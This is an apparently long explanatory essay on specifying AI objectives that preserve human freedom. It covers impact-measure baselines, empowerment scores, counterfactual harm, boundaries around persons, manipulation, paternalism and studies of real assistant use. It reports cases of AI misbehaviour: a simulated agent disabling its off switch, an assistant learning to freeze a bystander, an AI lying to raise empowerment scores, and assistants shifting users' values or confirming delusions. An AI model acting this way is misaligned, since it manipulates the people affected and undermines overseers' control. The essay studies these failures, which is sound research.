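An objective of this kind can avoid the circle by giving up protected choices. Suppose an AI maximises total satisfaction. A man would gain 5 units from sleeping on his back, but each of his 1,000 neighbours would gain 0.01 from knowing that he sleeps on his belly. The neighbours' total gain of 10 exceeds his 5, so the AI would make him sleep on his belly. Glisic's survey has a similar weakness. If the neighbours value regulating how other people sleep, their freedom scores will rise when the man has to comply.

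An objective can also keep protected choices and give up unanimity. Sher's combined score partly does this, because it can reject a ban on criticism that every resident wants. But it doesn't fully protect anyone's right to criticise, since a large enough gain in satisfaction would still outweigh the loss.

Sen's and Gibbard's theorems don't apply to measures that ignore what people want, such as the number of options, empowerment, or P when every possible goal has equal weight, because these measures don't require respect for unanimous preferences. They don't guarantee protection for personal choices either. An AI that maximised P could take away Lena's choice of religion if this gave enough other people more options. P also violates Mariotti and Veneziani's principle, as the example of Omar's driving lessons shows.

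None of the three theorems rules out fixed limits on what the AI itself may do, such as a ban on forcing anyone to read a book or preventing anyone from reading one. An AI with this limit would leave Prude and Lewd to decide for themselves, even though it could predict that both would like the result less than "only Prude reads". It could suggest a deal to reach that outcome, but they would have to make the deal themselves.

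## Deciding when someone has been made less free

A fixed limit on an AI's behaviour needs a test for when the AI has crossed it. The best-known limit of this kind is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others (*On Liberty*, 1859). An AI that followed it would leave people alone unless they were about to harm somebody, and presumably would do no harm itself. It would therefore need a definition of harm, and Mill never gave a precise one.

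Counting any reduction in someone's options as harm would be too broad, since Omar would then harm Lena by taking the last seat on a train. Mill wrote that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, but the losers have no right to be spared the disappointment unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. So for Mill it matters how Omar got the seat. A count of Lena's options doesn't show how he got it, because the count falls by one whether he queued for the seat or pushed her out of the way.

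AI assistants make the problem harder because they can win scarce resources for their users so often. Claire Yang and colleagues, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Each booking, like taking the last seat, involves no fraud or force. But if the assistant books every room the moment it becomes free, the manager's colleagues can no longer plan their own work. Testing the bookings one at a time would miss this, so a good test has to cover the assistant's whole policy.

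### One snowfall and four comparisons

"Less free" is a comparison, so a definition also has to specify what the AI should compare a person's situation with. Suppose Lena can reach eight places on Monday morning, before it snows. An AI drives Omar's snowplough and clears the roads he uses, including one that is useful to Lena, and by evening she can reach five places. If the plough had stayed in its shed, she could have reached four. If the AI had driven it around at random, it would have cleared more of her roads by accident, and she could have reached six on average.

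| Compared with | Places Lena could reach | Effect of what the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| That morning | 8 | 3 fewer |
| An AI that does nothing | 4 | 1 more |
| An AI that acts at random | 6 | 1 fewer |
| What Lena is entitled to, if every household has a right to clear main roads | 7 | 2 fewer |
| What Lena is entitled to, if Omar may use his plough as he likes | 4 | 1 more |

Whether the AI has made Lena less free depends on which of the table's five rows applies. An AI with a strict rule against reducing anyone's freedom would have broken it in three of them.

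An AI seems to need two comparisons, one to measure how much freedom someone has lost and another to judge whether the loss was wrong. Using only the entitlement comparison would fit the idea of trampling on people, which seems to mean taking something they have a right to, but it would change what "free" means. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that if people lose freedom only when somebody violates their rights, a rightly imprisoned murderer is no less free than anyone else. It seems better to say that the murderer has lost a great deal of freedom and that the state was justified in taking it.

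### Comparing with the past, or with doing nothing

AI researchers first studied these comparisons, which they call baselines, to stop robots from breaking things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent meant to carry out a task without needless damage, even if nobody has listed everything it shouldn't damage. The agent loses points according to how far the world has moved from a baseline.

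If the baseline is the past, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. On a scale where 1 means ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the sushi alone. With the past as the baseline and either of two fairly sophisticated measures of change, the agent took the dish off the belt and scored 0. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the original state, and the agent loses points even though it didn't cause the change.

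People use up their options all the time, by eating, selling things, having children and retiring. An AI that compared Lena's options today with those she had yesterday would have a reason to stop her from using them up.

Comparing with an AI that does nothing avoids this problem, because the customer eats the sushi either way. But a second simulation shows that this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent rescues it, which earns a reward. After collecting the reward, the agent can get closer to the baseline, in which the vase breaks, by putting the vase back on the belt. It did this with several of the penalties. The medical equivalent would be an AI that earns a reward for curing Lena of a fatal illness and then reduces its penalty by letting her die of something else.

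Krakovna and colleagues avoid both faults with a baseline that restarts at every step. They compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, predicting what would follow in each case if the agent then did nothing more. The agent is penalised for each effect only once, when it acts, so it can't regain points by breaking the vase later. With this baseline and a suitable measure of change, the agent behaved well in the sushi and vase simulations.

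However, an agent that is penalised for each effect only once also has no reason to clean up after itself. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020), a forum post by Krakovna, gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. Once the door is open, doing nothing leaves it open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, a car that has already got up to speed will keep rolling through a red light if its driver does nothing. Hitting a pedestrian ahead is then part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the driver no reason to brake. Neither version of the baseline distinguishes undoing the task, which is bad, from undoing a danger the agent created, which is good. One remedy is to go back to the baseline in which the agent never acted, and to reward the agent only while the task remains done, so that it would lose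 its reward if it put the vase back.

Doing nothing also becomes a worse baseline the more an AI has to do. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash whenever the driver stops steering. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the passenger doesn't count as harm. Similarly, if an AI ran a city's electricity supply and doing nothing meant a blackout, it could cut off one district every evening and still leave the residents there with more options than the baseline would.

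A reader of the 2020 post suggested that a baseline should reflect what ought to happen. Vika answered that it only shows what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalised for things it didn't cause. If someone dies while an AI sits unused, the death isn't part of the AI's impact. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each new environment, which this kind of research tends to avoid. A default baseline is reasonable for a robot with a vase in its way. But if Lena is starving and an AI in charge of a warehouse full of food does nothing, most people would want to know whether she had a right to the food.

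### Which losses count

After choosing a baseline, a developer still has to decide how to measure the difference. The simplest method would be to calculate Lena's total freedom in both cases and subtract. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a total can hide losses. If an AI closes Lena's church and opens a gym, she can still reach eight places and has the same 3 bits of empowerment as before. Their own measure, relative reachability, goes through the possible states one at a time:

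d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

R is how easily the agent could reach state s from its current state, where 1 means immediately and 0 means never. Taking the maximum with 0 stops gains from cancelling losses. Lena has nine possible places, including the church and the gym, so the measure gives a loss of 1/9 for the church and nothing for the gym.

Counting every loss separately is much closer to what people mean by trampling, since someone who has lost her church doesn't get it back by gaining a gym. But it also counts taking the last seat as a loss to someone else, and nearly everything anyone does closes some possibility for someone. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state of the world a weight, which the AI could learn from human feedback. The church would then matter more than the seat, but the measure would depend on somebody's values.

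Relative reachability also measures what the agent can reach, which may be quite different from what Lena can do. The same is true of attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed from it. It measures how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals and penalises any change, up or down. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner admits that it would miss vases broken on the other side of the planet, because the damage would never affect what the agent itself could do. Presumably an AI could also ruin the lives of people far away without a penalty.

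Protecting the agent's options can work against the people in charge of it. Krakovna and colleagues tested some of their penalties in a simulation where the agent could disable its off switch. When the penalty counted only options lost relative to doing nothing, the agent disabled the switch. Staying on gave it more options than doing nothing would have, and the penalty ignored gains.

Turner's later idea of non-obstruction (2020) measures people's abilities instead. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal in some chosen set, people would do at least as well with the AI switched on as off. Closing Lena's church fails the test as long as going to church is in the set. Omar's snowplough passes if the five places Lena can reach with it include every place she could reach without it.

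In 2022, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed measuring counterfactual harm, which is how much worse off a person is than they would have been under a default action, with everything else held fixed. Suppose Lena's bus turns up on half of all mornings. One AI sends a taxi on 60% of the mornings when the bus doesn't come, so she gets to work on 80% of mornings. Another AI cancels the bus and sends a taxi that turns up on 80% of mornings, whether or not the bus would have come. Lena gets to work equally often under both plans, so a measure that compared only averages would rate them the same. Under the second plan, however, she is stranded on 10% of mornings when her bus would have come. If getting to work is worth 1, the average counterfactual harm is 0 under the first plan and 0.1 under the second.

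An AI would need a good causal model to calculate counterfactual harm, since nobody observes what would otherwise have happened. The measure also depends only on how things turn out. Suppose Lena always drives to work by the river, and a traffic AI sets the lights so that she would get stuck on any other route. She arrives on time every day, so she suffers no counterfactual harm. Her effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does, was zero before and still is. Her goal-attainment capability does fall, because it covers goals she might have but doesn't, and she could no longer get to the hospital if she wanted to. It is the only one of these measures that can detect the restriction before she tries another route.

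### Bans and prices

An AI can treat a loss of freedom as forbidden, or weigh it against benefits. A ban fits the words "without trampling others" better, but it may be impossible to obey. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham consider requiring that their long-term score for human power never fall, or never fall below its starting value. They note that the resulting problem may have no solution. In the snowfall example, if Lena must keep all eight places and the plough can save only six, the AI breaks the rule whatever it does, even if it does nothing.

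Whether an AI can obey a ban on making anyone less free depends on the baseline for comparison. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI never acted, it can always obey by never acting, but it may be able to do very little else. In a town where clearing any road pushes some snow onto another, doing nothing might be the only permitted plan. Once the AI has started work, it is no longer guaranteed a way to obey, because it may be unable to restore the situation that inaction would have produced.

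Krakovna and colleagues reject bans for a similar reason. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, however much anyone wants one, because it can't put the eggs back together. They use a price instead, so at each step the agent receives

reward − β · d,

where d is the deviation from the baseline and β sets the price. Suppose β is 100, and breaking either a vase or some eggs makes 5% of states unreachable. The penalty is 5 in both cases. The agent will walk around the vase to avoid it, since that costs only a few steps, but it will break the eggs if the omelette is worth 50.

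A penalty works well for eggs. But if d measured Lena's reach instead of the agent's, the same formula would let the AI take away half of everything she could do whenever a task was worth more than 50. Glisic's multiplier has the same weakness, and so does Heitzig and Potham's combined score, which protects a person's last choice only while few enough other people stand to gain. A higher β makes such trades rarer but also makes the AI less useful. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever did best on a hidden score for what the designer really wanted, but nobody has such a score for a city.

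Treating all violations as equally bad is also dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues tested one measure that considers only how easily the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. In a simulation where the agent had to move a box, this measure gave it no reason to avoid pushing the box permanently into a corner, and the measure failed with every baseline. A rule that recorded only whether an AI had trampled on anyone would likewise give the AI no reason to spare others after the first victim.

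A developer could combine the two approaches by banning a few acts outright, such as killing or imprisoning people, and penalising other losses of freedom. The developer would then have to list the banned acts and set the size of the penalties.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant's objective leaves other people out altogether. They first published the paper in November 2025 and have since revised it. An assistant serves one person, the user, while another, the bystander, lives in the same space. Each person's score is their effective empowerment added up over time, with later steps discounted. The bystander's disempowerment is

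D = (bystander's score under a reference policy) − (bystander's score under the assistant's policy).

If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. Because the score is calculated over a whole run, the definition can cover the case of the manager's assistant that takes every meeting room, even though each booking alone has little effect.

They also prove that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses trade-offs often enough for the losses to exceed anything the bystander gains elsewhere. A trade-off is an action that raises the user's prospects and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference policy. For example, suppose the assistant makes three more of these choices per run than the reference policy does, and each lowers the bystander's prospects by at least 0.2 bits. The losses then total at least 0.6 bits, so the condition holds if the bystander's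 other gains come to at most 0.5 bits. The proof is little more than adding up gains and losses. It explains why an assistant can do harm without malice, but experiments are needed to find out how often real assistants meet the condition.

Yang and colleagues built simulated worlds in which a user and a bystander walk around a grid towards their own goals. Boxes can block their way, and an assistant can move the boxes. In 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of cases, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred a particular goal and tried to help the user reach it disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of cases.

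The comparison is mildly encouraging for the idea of maximising freedom. The assistant with that objective may have harmed the bystander less often because it tries to open as many routes as possible for the user, and the bystander can use some of them too, whereas an assistant aiming for one destination has no reason to clear any other path. But even the better objective harmed the bystander in at least a quarter of the grids. The percentages are also a poor guide to how common the problem is in real life, because the program that generated the grids always boxed the user in at the start and kept the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user needed help and the bystander didn't.

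The most worrying result came when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do this more and more during training, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. This is probably because one person's unpredictable behaviour can lower another's empowerment, as with the shared lamp, and freezing the bystander prevents this.

The assistant also caused harm by failing to act. In one layout, it pushed a box into a narrow hallway and trapped the bystander behind it. It could have pulled the box back out, but it never did, because the bystander's movements didn't affect its reward. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. With a random reference policy, an assistant can disempower the bystander without moving anything. A random assistant sometimes clears the bystander's path by accident, so one that never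 clears it leaves the bystander worse off by comparison, as in the example of Omar's plough and Lena.

Giving the assistant fewer abilities didn't reliably make it safer. In the hand-designed layouts of the earlier version, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them was less useful to the user and did about as much harm to the bystander, partly because it couldn't undo its own mistakes. An assistant with more abilities has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. For example, an assistant with no body can move boxes from a distance and never blocks a hallway itself. Whether it uses its abilities considerately depends on its objective.

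The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%), far above the rates for the random grids, because all 110 are variations on a single layout that the researchers designed by hand, with a narrow hallway and a user trapped in a corner. They varied only the positions of the goals and of a key that people had to collect first. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there.

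The assistant with the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment during training in about half of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The gains were small. In the earlier version of the paper, the bystander's empowerment in the layouts where it rose was about 2% higher than with a random assistant. The bystander also reached goals more often, but the user reached them significantly less often than with an assistant that served her alone.

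How much the user's loss matters again depends on the baseline. In the layout that Yang and colleagues examined most closely, she still did better than with a random assistant. She lost only the extra benefit of an assistant that ignored everyone else, which she may never have been entitled to. But people who pay for an assistant will notice the difference, and a company that sells one has a reason to leave bystanders out of its objective. An assistant on a busy street would also have to estimate the empowerment of everyone there.

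The people in these experiments are simple programs that follow the shortest path to their goals. They never complain or move the box themselves, and they don't learn to avoid the assistant. The researchers' method of estimating empowerment is also limited. Their program has a person take each possible first step, then moves everyone at random, including the assistant, and records where the person ends up. The estimate therefore shows how much control the bystander would have if the assistant began acting randomly at that moment. An assistant ready to block every exit the bystander tried would barely affect the estimate until it had moved a box.

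A random reference policy is also hard to justify outside a grid world. An assistant that shuffles boxes at random is a nuisance at worst, but a car that steered at random would kill people, so nearly any other driver would look empowering by comparison. The definition works with any reference policy, so a developer could use one that respects everyone's rights, but someone would have to write that policy first.

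### Boundaries around persons

Another approach is to draw a boundary around each person that the AI may not cross without permission, rather than measure what each person loses. Andrew Critch developed a version of this idea in a series of forum posts in 2022, and David Dalrymple has proposed using such boundaries in formal safety specifications for AI. Taking the last seat on a train doesn't cross Lena's boundary, however much it inconveniences her, but freezing her where she stands does, however much it would help Omar. An AI can follow this rule without information about what Lena wants or how many options she has.

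Critch's formal version divides the world into a person's inside, the outside, and a boundary between them, such as the skin and senses. The outside is supposed to affect the inside only through the boundary. The amount of influence that gets past it is

I(inside at the next step; outside now | inside now, boundary now),

which is the information that the outside gives about the person's next internal state to someone who already knows the present state of the inside and the boundary. If Lena reads a letter, its effect on her passes through her eyes, and the measure can be 0. If something reaches her organs without passing through the boundary as the model describes it, the measure is positive.

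The measure depends heavily on the model's time steps and level of detail. A knife goes through the skin first, so if the time steps are short enough and the skin is described in enough detail, the state of the skin at one moment may account for the state of the organs at the next. The measure could then be close to 0 even for a stabbing. A surgeon's knife and a mugger's also take much the same path, so the rule needs the words "without permission" to distinguish a stabbing from the operation Lena agreed to.

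Another limitation is that boundaries protect people only from invasion. They would stop the assistant from freezing the bystander, but not from leaving a box in the hallway, since the box never touches anyone. An AI could also buy all the land around Lena's house and fence it off without crossing her boundary. Compossible property rights have the same gap. A developer could close it by including a right of way in Lena's boundary, but the boundary would then depend on a decision about what she is entitled to, which is harder to determine than where her skin is and was the hardest comparison to settle in the snowfall example.

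Somebody has to decide where each person's protected space ends. If the law draws the lines, the AI will inherit the law's mistakes, and for most of history the law gave many people hardly any protected space. If people draw their own, their claims may conflict, as when Lena claims the view from her window and Omar claims the right to build in front of it. An AI could instead search its world model for boundaries where little influence passes between one part of the world and another. It would find them around people, but also around companies, armies and families. An AI that treated a family as a single unit might then fail to stop a husband from beating his wife, because intervening would cross the family's boundary.

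## Manipulation, dependence and choices that harm the chooser

An AI can change what Lena wants without crossing any boundary around her, because words reach her through her eyes and ears. Suppose she can reach eight places and enjoys visiting all of them. For a year, her AI assistant mentions an accident whenever she plans a journey and praises her whenever she stays in. By the end she goes only to the shop, and says she is happy with that. The assistant has largely decided how she lives, even though she can still reach all eight places and nobody has forced her to do anything.

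### Wanting to want something

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people's desires about their desires show which ones are their own. A smoker who craves a cigarette may wish she didn't, and when she gives in, she acts on a desire she rejects. Another smoker may be glad of the craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt held that a willing addict like this takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped himself.

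This explains the difference between the smoker who turns left at the fork and the mother who turns left for her children. It doesn't explain what is wrong in Lena's case, because the assistant has also changed her desires about her desires, and she is glad that she likes staying in. Asking what she thinks of those desires only leads to another level, which the assistant could also have changed.

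Other philosophers therefore ask how a person came to have a desire. John Christman's condition is roughly that she wouldn't disown the desire if she reflected on its history. Lena might well disown hers if she read a year of her conversations. But if the assistant had also taught her to be grateful for its guidance, she would feel grateful when she read them and wouldn't disown the desire.

Desires can also shrink without anyone intending it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, and distinguishes them from preferences changed deliberately. A runner who loses a leg and teaches herself to care about chess has changed her preferences on purpose, whereas the fox doesn't know why it no longer wants the grapes.

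One test for an adaptive preference is to restore the missing option and see whether the person takes it, but this test can fail. A woman whose village barred her from school as a girl may turn down a place at 60 because she has built a life without schooling. Her refusal doesn't show that she never wanted to go.

To detect manipulation or adaptation, an AI would have to find out what a person wants, whether she wants to want it, how the desire arose, and what she would want if she had other options. Her behaviour reveals very little of this. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. She may have forgotten or be confused, the medicine may be making her feel ill, or she may have decided to refuse it. A reminder would help her if she forgot, but would only pressure her if she had decided to refuse.

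### Scoring a person whose wants have changed

Lena has as many options and as much empowerment as she had before her assistant changed her. Her effective empowerment falls to zero, but the same would have happened if she had settled down of her own accord.

Her goal-attainment capability doesn't change, as long as she would still get to the station if she wanted to. The basic version of the objective in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives every possible goal equal weight, so the AI at least gains nothing directly by changing which goals she has. This is an advantage over trying to satisfy her preferences.

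Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the AI could learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly, but the advantage then disappears. Suppose Jill is equally likely to want to be a teacher, which she could certainly become, or a doctor, which she would manage half the time. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, her weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. If the AI talks her out of medicine until it is 99% sure that she wants to teach, the sum rises to 0.99. She gains about 0.67 bits, although she is no more able to become a doctor than before.

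A developer could try to represent Frankfurt's idea by adding mental states, such as no longer craving cigarettes, to the list of goals. A smoker's capability for that goal would show whether she could lose the craving if she wanted to. But the AI would need to know what she craves, and unless somebody weighted the list, the goal of craving cigarettes twice as much would count equally.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that any AI built to fulfil people's intentions has a similar incentive. An intention is easier to fulfil if the AI has helped to shape it, so a system that gets better at its task will tend to change what people intend. It can do so without lying, coercing anyone or seeking power. The paper tests this with simulated assistants that learn from experience which actions to recommend. Small random biases in their recommendations could grow. Assistants that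 could affect people's values changed them drastically, even when they had only a tenth or a hundredth as much influence as other sources.

A weak influence can have a large effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose influences other than an AI move Lena's opinion by one unit a day, in a random direction each day. They mostly cancel out, so after 400 days they have typically moved her by about 20 units (the square root of 400). An AI that moves her by only 0.05 units a day, but always in the same direction, will also have moved her by 20. After 1,600 days, the figures are 40 for the other influences and 80 for the AI.

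As a remedy, the paper proposes making the preservation of people's agency a separate objective from fulfilling their intentions, and perhaps putting a fixed limit on an AI's influence over values. A limit would help against steady pressure on people's values, but it would also restrict a good teacher, who changes what students care about by giving them reasons. The paper also proposes that AI systems take over more of the judging of whether people are losing agency, because people's feeling of control is easy to manipulate. That may be true, but it would put an AI in the position Berlin warned about, of telling people that they are less free than they think.

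### False beliefs that give people more options

People's beliefs about each other partly determine what they can achieve. Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot might therefore deceive people about how others will behave, if correct beliefs would leave those people less able to reach their goals. They expect this mainly where acting on accurate beliefs tends to produce a result that is bad for everyone.

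Suppose a storm blocks the lane that Omar and Lena share. Either could dig a footpath alone, and both could then reach four places. If both dig, they can clear the whole lane and reach eight each. Each prefers to dig if the other stays in bed, but to stay in bed if the other digs. With accurate beliefs, one digs and the other stays in bed. If the AI falsely tells each that the other is ill, both dig, and their combined score P rises from 1 to 2 (with ξ = 1).

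The AI would have no reason to lie if each of them were willing to dig as long as the other did. It has an incentive to deceive people when the best joint result requires them to do something they wouldn't do if they knew what the others were doing.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the divergence between people's beliefs about each other and the AI's own model of how people behave. Suppose Lena thinks there is a 10% chance that Omar will dig, while the AI, having lied to him too, puts it at 90%. By a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap is

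0.9 × log2(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits.

Omar's false belief adds another 2.5 bits. Suppose the AI multiplies the total by some weight and subtracts the result from P. The lie raises P by at most 1 bit, so any weight above about 0.2 deters the AI from telling it. Deterring a lie that gave people far more options would require a higher weight.

This penalty covers only beliefs about what other people will do. The AI could still get both of them out of bed by making up a second storm, and the penalty doesn't stop it from changing what they want.

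The penalty could also cause harm by making the AI too candid. Heitzig and Potham want the penalty to encourage the AI to share its model of human behaviour with people. The AI would then have a reason to tell the developer that Joe is bluffing about the price of his house, or to tell Omar's wife that he will probably leave her. People need some control over what others can predict about them, and a penalty on false beliefs takes no account of this need.

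### Choices that remove later choices

Some people choose to give up their freedom. Mill's harm principle leaves people alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he made an exception for anyone who sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice would end it. He admitted that this reasoning applies much more widely. Soldiers, nuns and borrowers also give up later choices, and few people would want an AI to stop them.

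Other limits help people govern themselves. A smoker might ask her AI to lock away her cigarettes and ignore her if she begs for them tonight. An AI that obeyed every present choice would unlock them as soon as she begged, and one that counted her options would have a reason not to lock them up. Goal-attainment capability works better, because with no cigarettes within reach she is more likely to catch her train if she wants to.

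But an AI that maximises future freedom will also tend to protect people from irreversible choices they really want to make. Suppose Lena has eight goals to choose from every year, or 3 bits. This year only, the AI can also offer her a contract to obey an employer for the rest of her life. The extra option raises her score to 3.17 bits this year, but if she signs, she will have 0 bits in every later year. If the AI simply adds up her bits over the years with a discount factor γ, it should offer her the contract only when

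0.17 > p × 3 × γ / (1 − γ),

where p is the probability that she will sign.

| Discount factor per year | The AI offers the contract if the chance that she signs is |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | anything up to 100% |
| 0.5 | below 5.7% |
| 0.9 | below 0.6% |
| 0.99 | below 0.06% |

Whoever sets the discount factor therefore decides whether Lena may sign, perhaps without having thought about such contracts. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score is stricter than this simple sum. With γ at 0.9 and the settings for inequality, bad years and uncertainty all at 1, the limit is about 0.18%. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they most probably won't do so. An AI like this would offer the contract only to people who don't want it.

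Respecting every present choice has the opposite fault. If the AI lets Lena sign, she has no choices for it to respect for the next 40 years. Her decision at 25 binds her at 30, 45 and 60, when she may want something quite different.

### Whether an AI should overrule someone

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. An AI designed to satisfy her preferences over her whole life might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. If she had a strong preference against manipulation, Wright thinks the AI would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. Wright would prefer an AI based on Kant's idea of autonomy, which would first respect her refusal and then help her overcome her fear.

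Both AIs might well say the same soothing things to the patient, but if she still refuses, Wright's AI treats her refusal as final. The preference-satisfying AI treats her consent as a means to her overall good, so it has a reason to act without her consent whenever it can find a better means.

Frankfurt's account gives the protective side a good reply. If the patient wishes she weren't afraid, her refusal comes from a desire she rejects, and treating her may serve her own will better than obeying her. People also make permanent decisions when they are drunk, exhausted or in despair, and many are later grateful to whoever stopped them. But this argument becomes more dangerous as measures of autonomy improve, because an AI could then produce evidence that a refusal wasn't the patient's own.

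Opponents of paternalism have often relied on Mill's point that people usually understand their own lives better than others do. A very capable AI would weaken that argument, since it might predict more accurately than a patient how she will feel about a treatment decision in a year. The case against overruling her then rests mainly on the claim that the decision is hers even if she gets it wrong. A further, practical argument is that a faulty AI could harm millions of patients by wrongly overruling them, far more than a doctor making the same mistake.

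Mill suggested a compromise for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the risk, the choice is normally his. An AI could likewise make sure that the patient understands her decision, give her time, ask her again, and then do as she says. This seems right for most medical decisions, but it doesn't settle Lena's contract, because somebody who fully understands it may still want to sign after a year's delay.

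### Becoming unable to do without help

People can also lose the ability to act for themselves without deciding to. Suppose an AI plans all of Lena's journeys. She can reach eight places with its help, but she forgets the roads and could reach only one without it. If the AI instead spends some of its time teaching her the roads, she can reach seven places with its help and four without it. An AI that assumes it will always be there will do the planning for her, because eight places (3 bits) is more than seven (2.81 bits).

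Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even minimising people's power. If we simplify this example by assuming that a failed AI just stops helping, teaching gives the higher average score once the assumed chance of failure is above about 9%. An accurate estimate of the risk might be much lower, so the developer may have to make the AI assume a higher risk than the evidence supports.

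### Evidence from people who use AI assistants

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for manipulation and dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The paper defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic to them, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition doesn't depend on how many options people have, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values can count as empowered within it.

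Transcripts seldom reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly had language models rate the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

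Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may never return to tell Claude. However, the conversations were rated by Claude models. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

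The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Thumbs up were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were less common than average where people seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. This is a serious problem for Glisic's plan to ask people how free they feel, since those who most need protection may give the highest scores.

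*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how assistants behave when a user's agency is at stake. It used one language model to write 500 requests for each of six kinds of behaviour, and another to grade the answers of 25 assistants, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
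| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or other ordinary benefits | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

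Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values, with 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models didn't always score higher. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

The grading depends on contested judgements about paternalism. An assistant loses points for making a major decision even when a stressed user begs it to, but gains points for helping someone give up money for the sake of a palindrome. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree with some of these choices, and they discourage developers from trying to maximise the scores. When 468 people graded a sample of the answers, the average agreement between one person and the rest was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The grading model's agreement with the average human score was higher, at 0.58, but that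 doesn't show that either set of grades reflects a correct understanding of agency.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, through diaries, interviews, and visits to their homes and workplaces. The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency, or control over their own lives. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%, partly by helping her leave a religious cult.

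Many of the same people worried about becoming dependent. Travis, who used AI to analyse data at work, caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". People with unstable lives reported the largest gains and used AI more freely in sensitive matters, so they may also have had the most to lose. The study relies largely on self-reports, so it can't show how often the gains were real. It also included only people who used AI daily, which leaves out anyone who had given up on AI after a bad experience.

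Beacock and colleagues sort the reported gains into five dimensions: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and dealing with institutions. Gains in dealing with institutions were the least common. A total across all five could rise while someone lost the ability to think a problem through alone.

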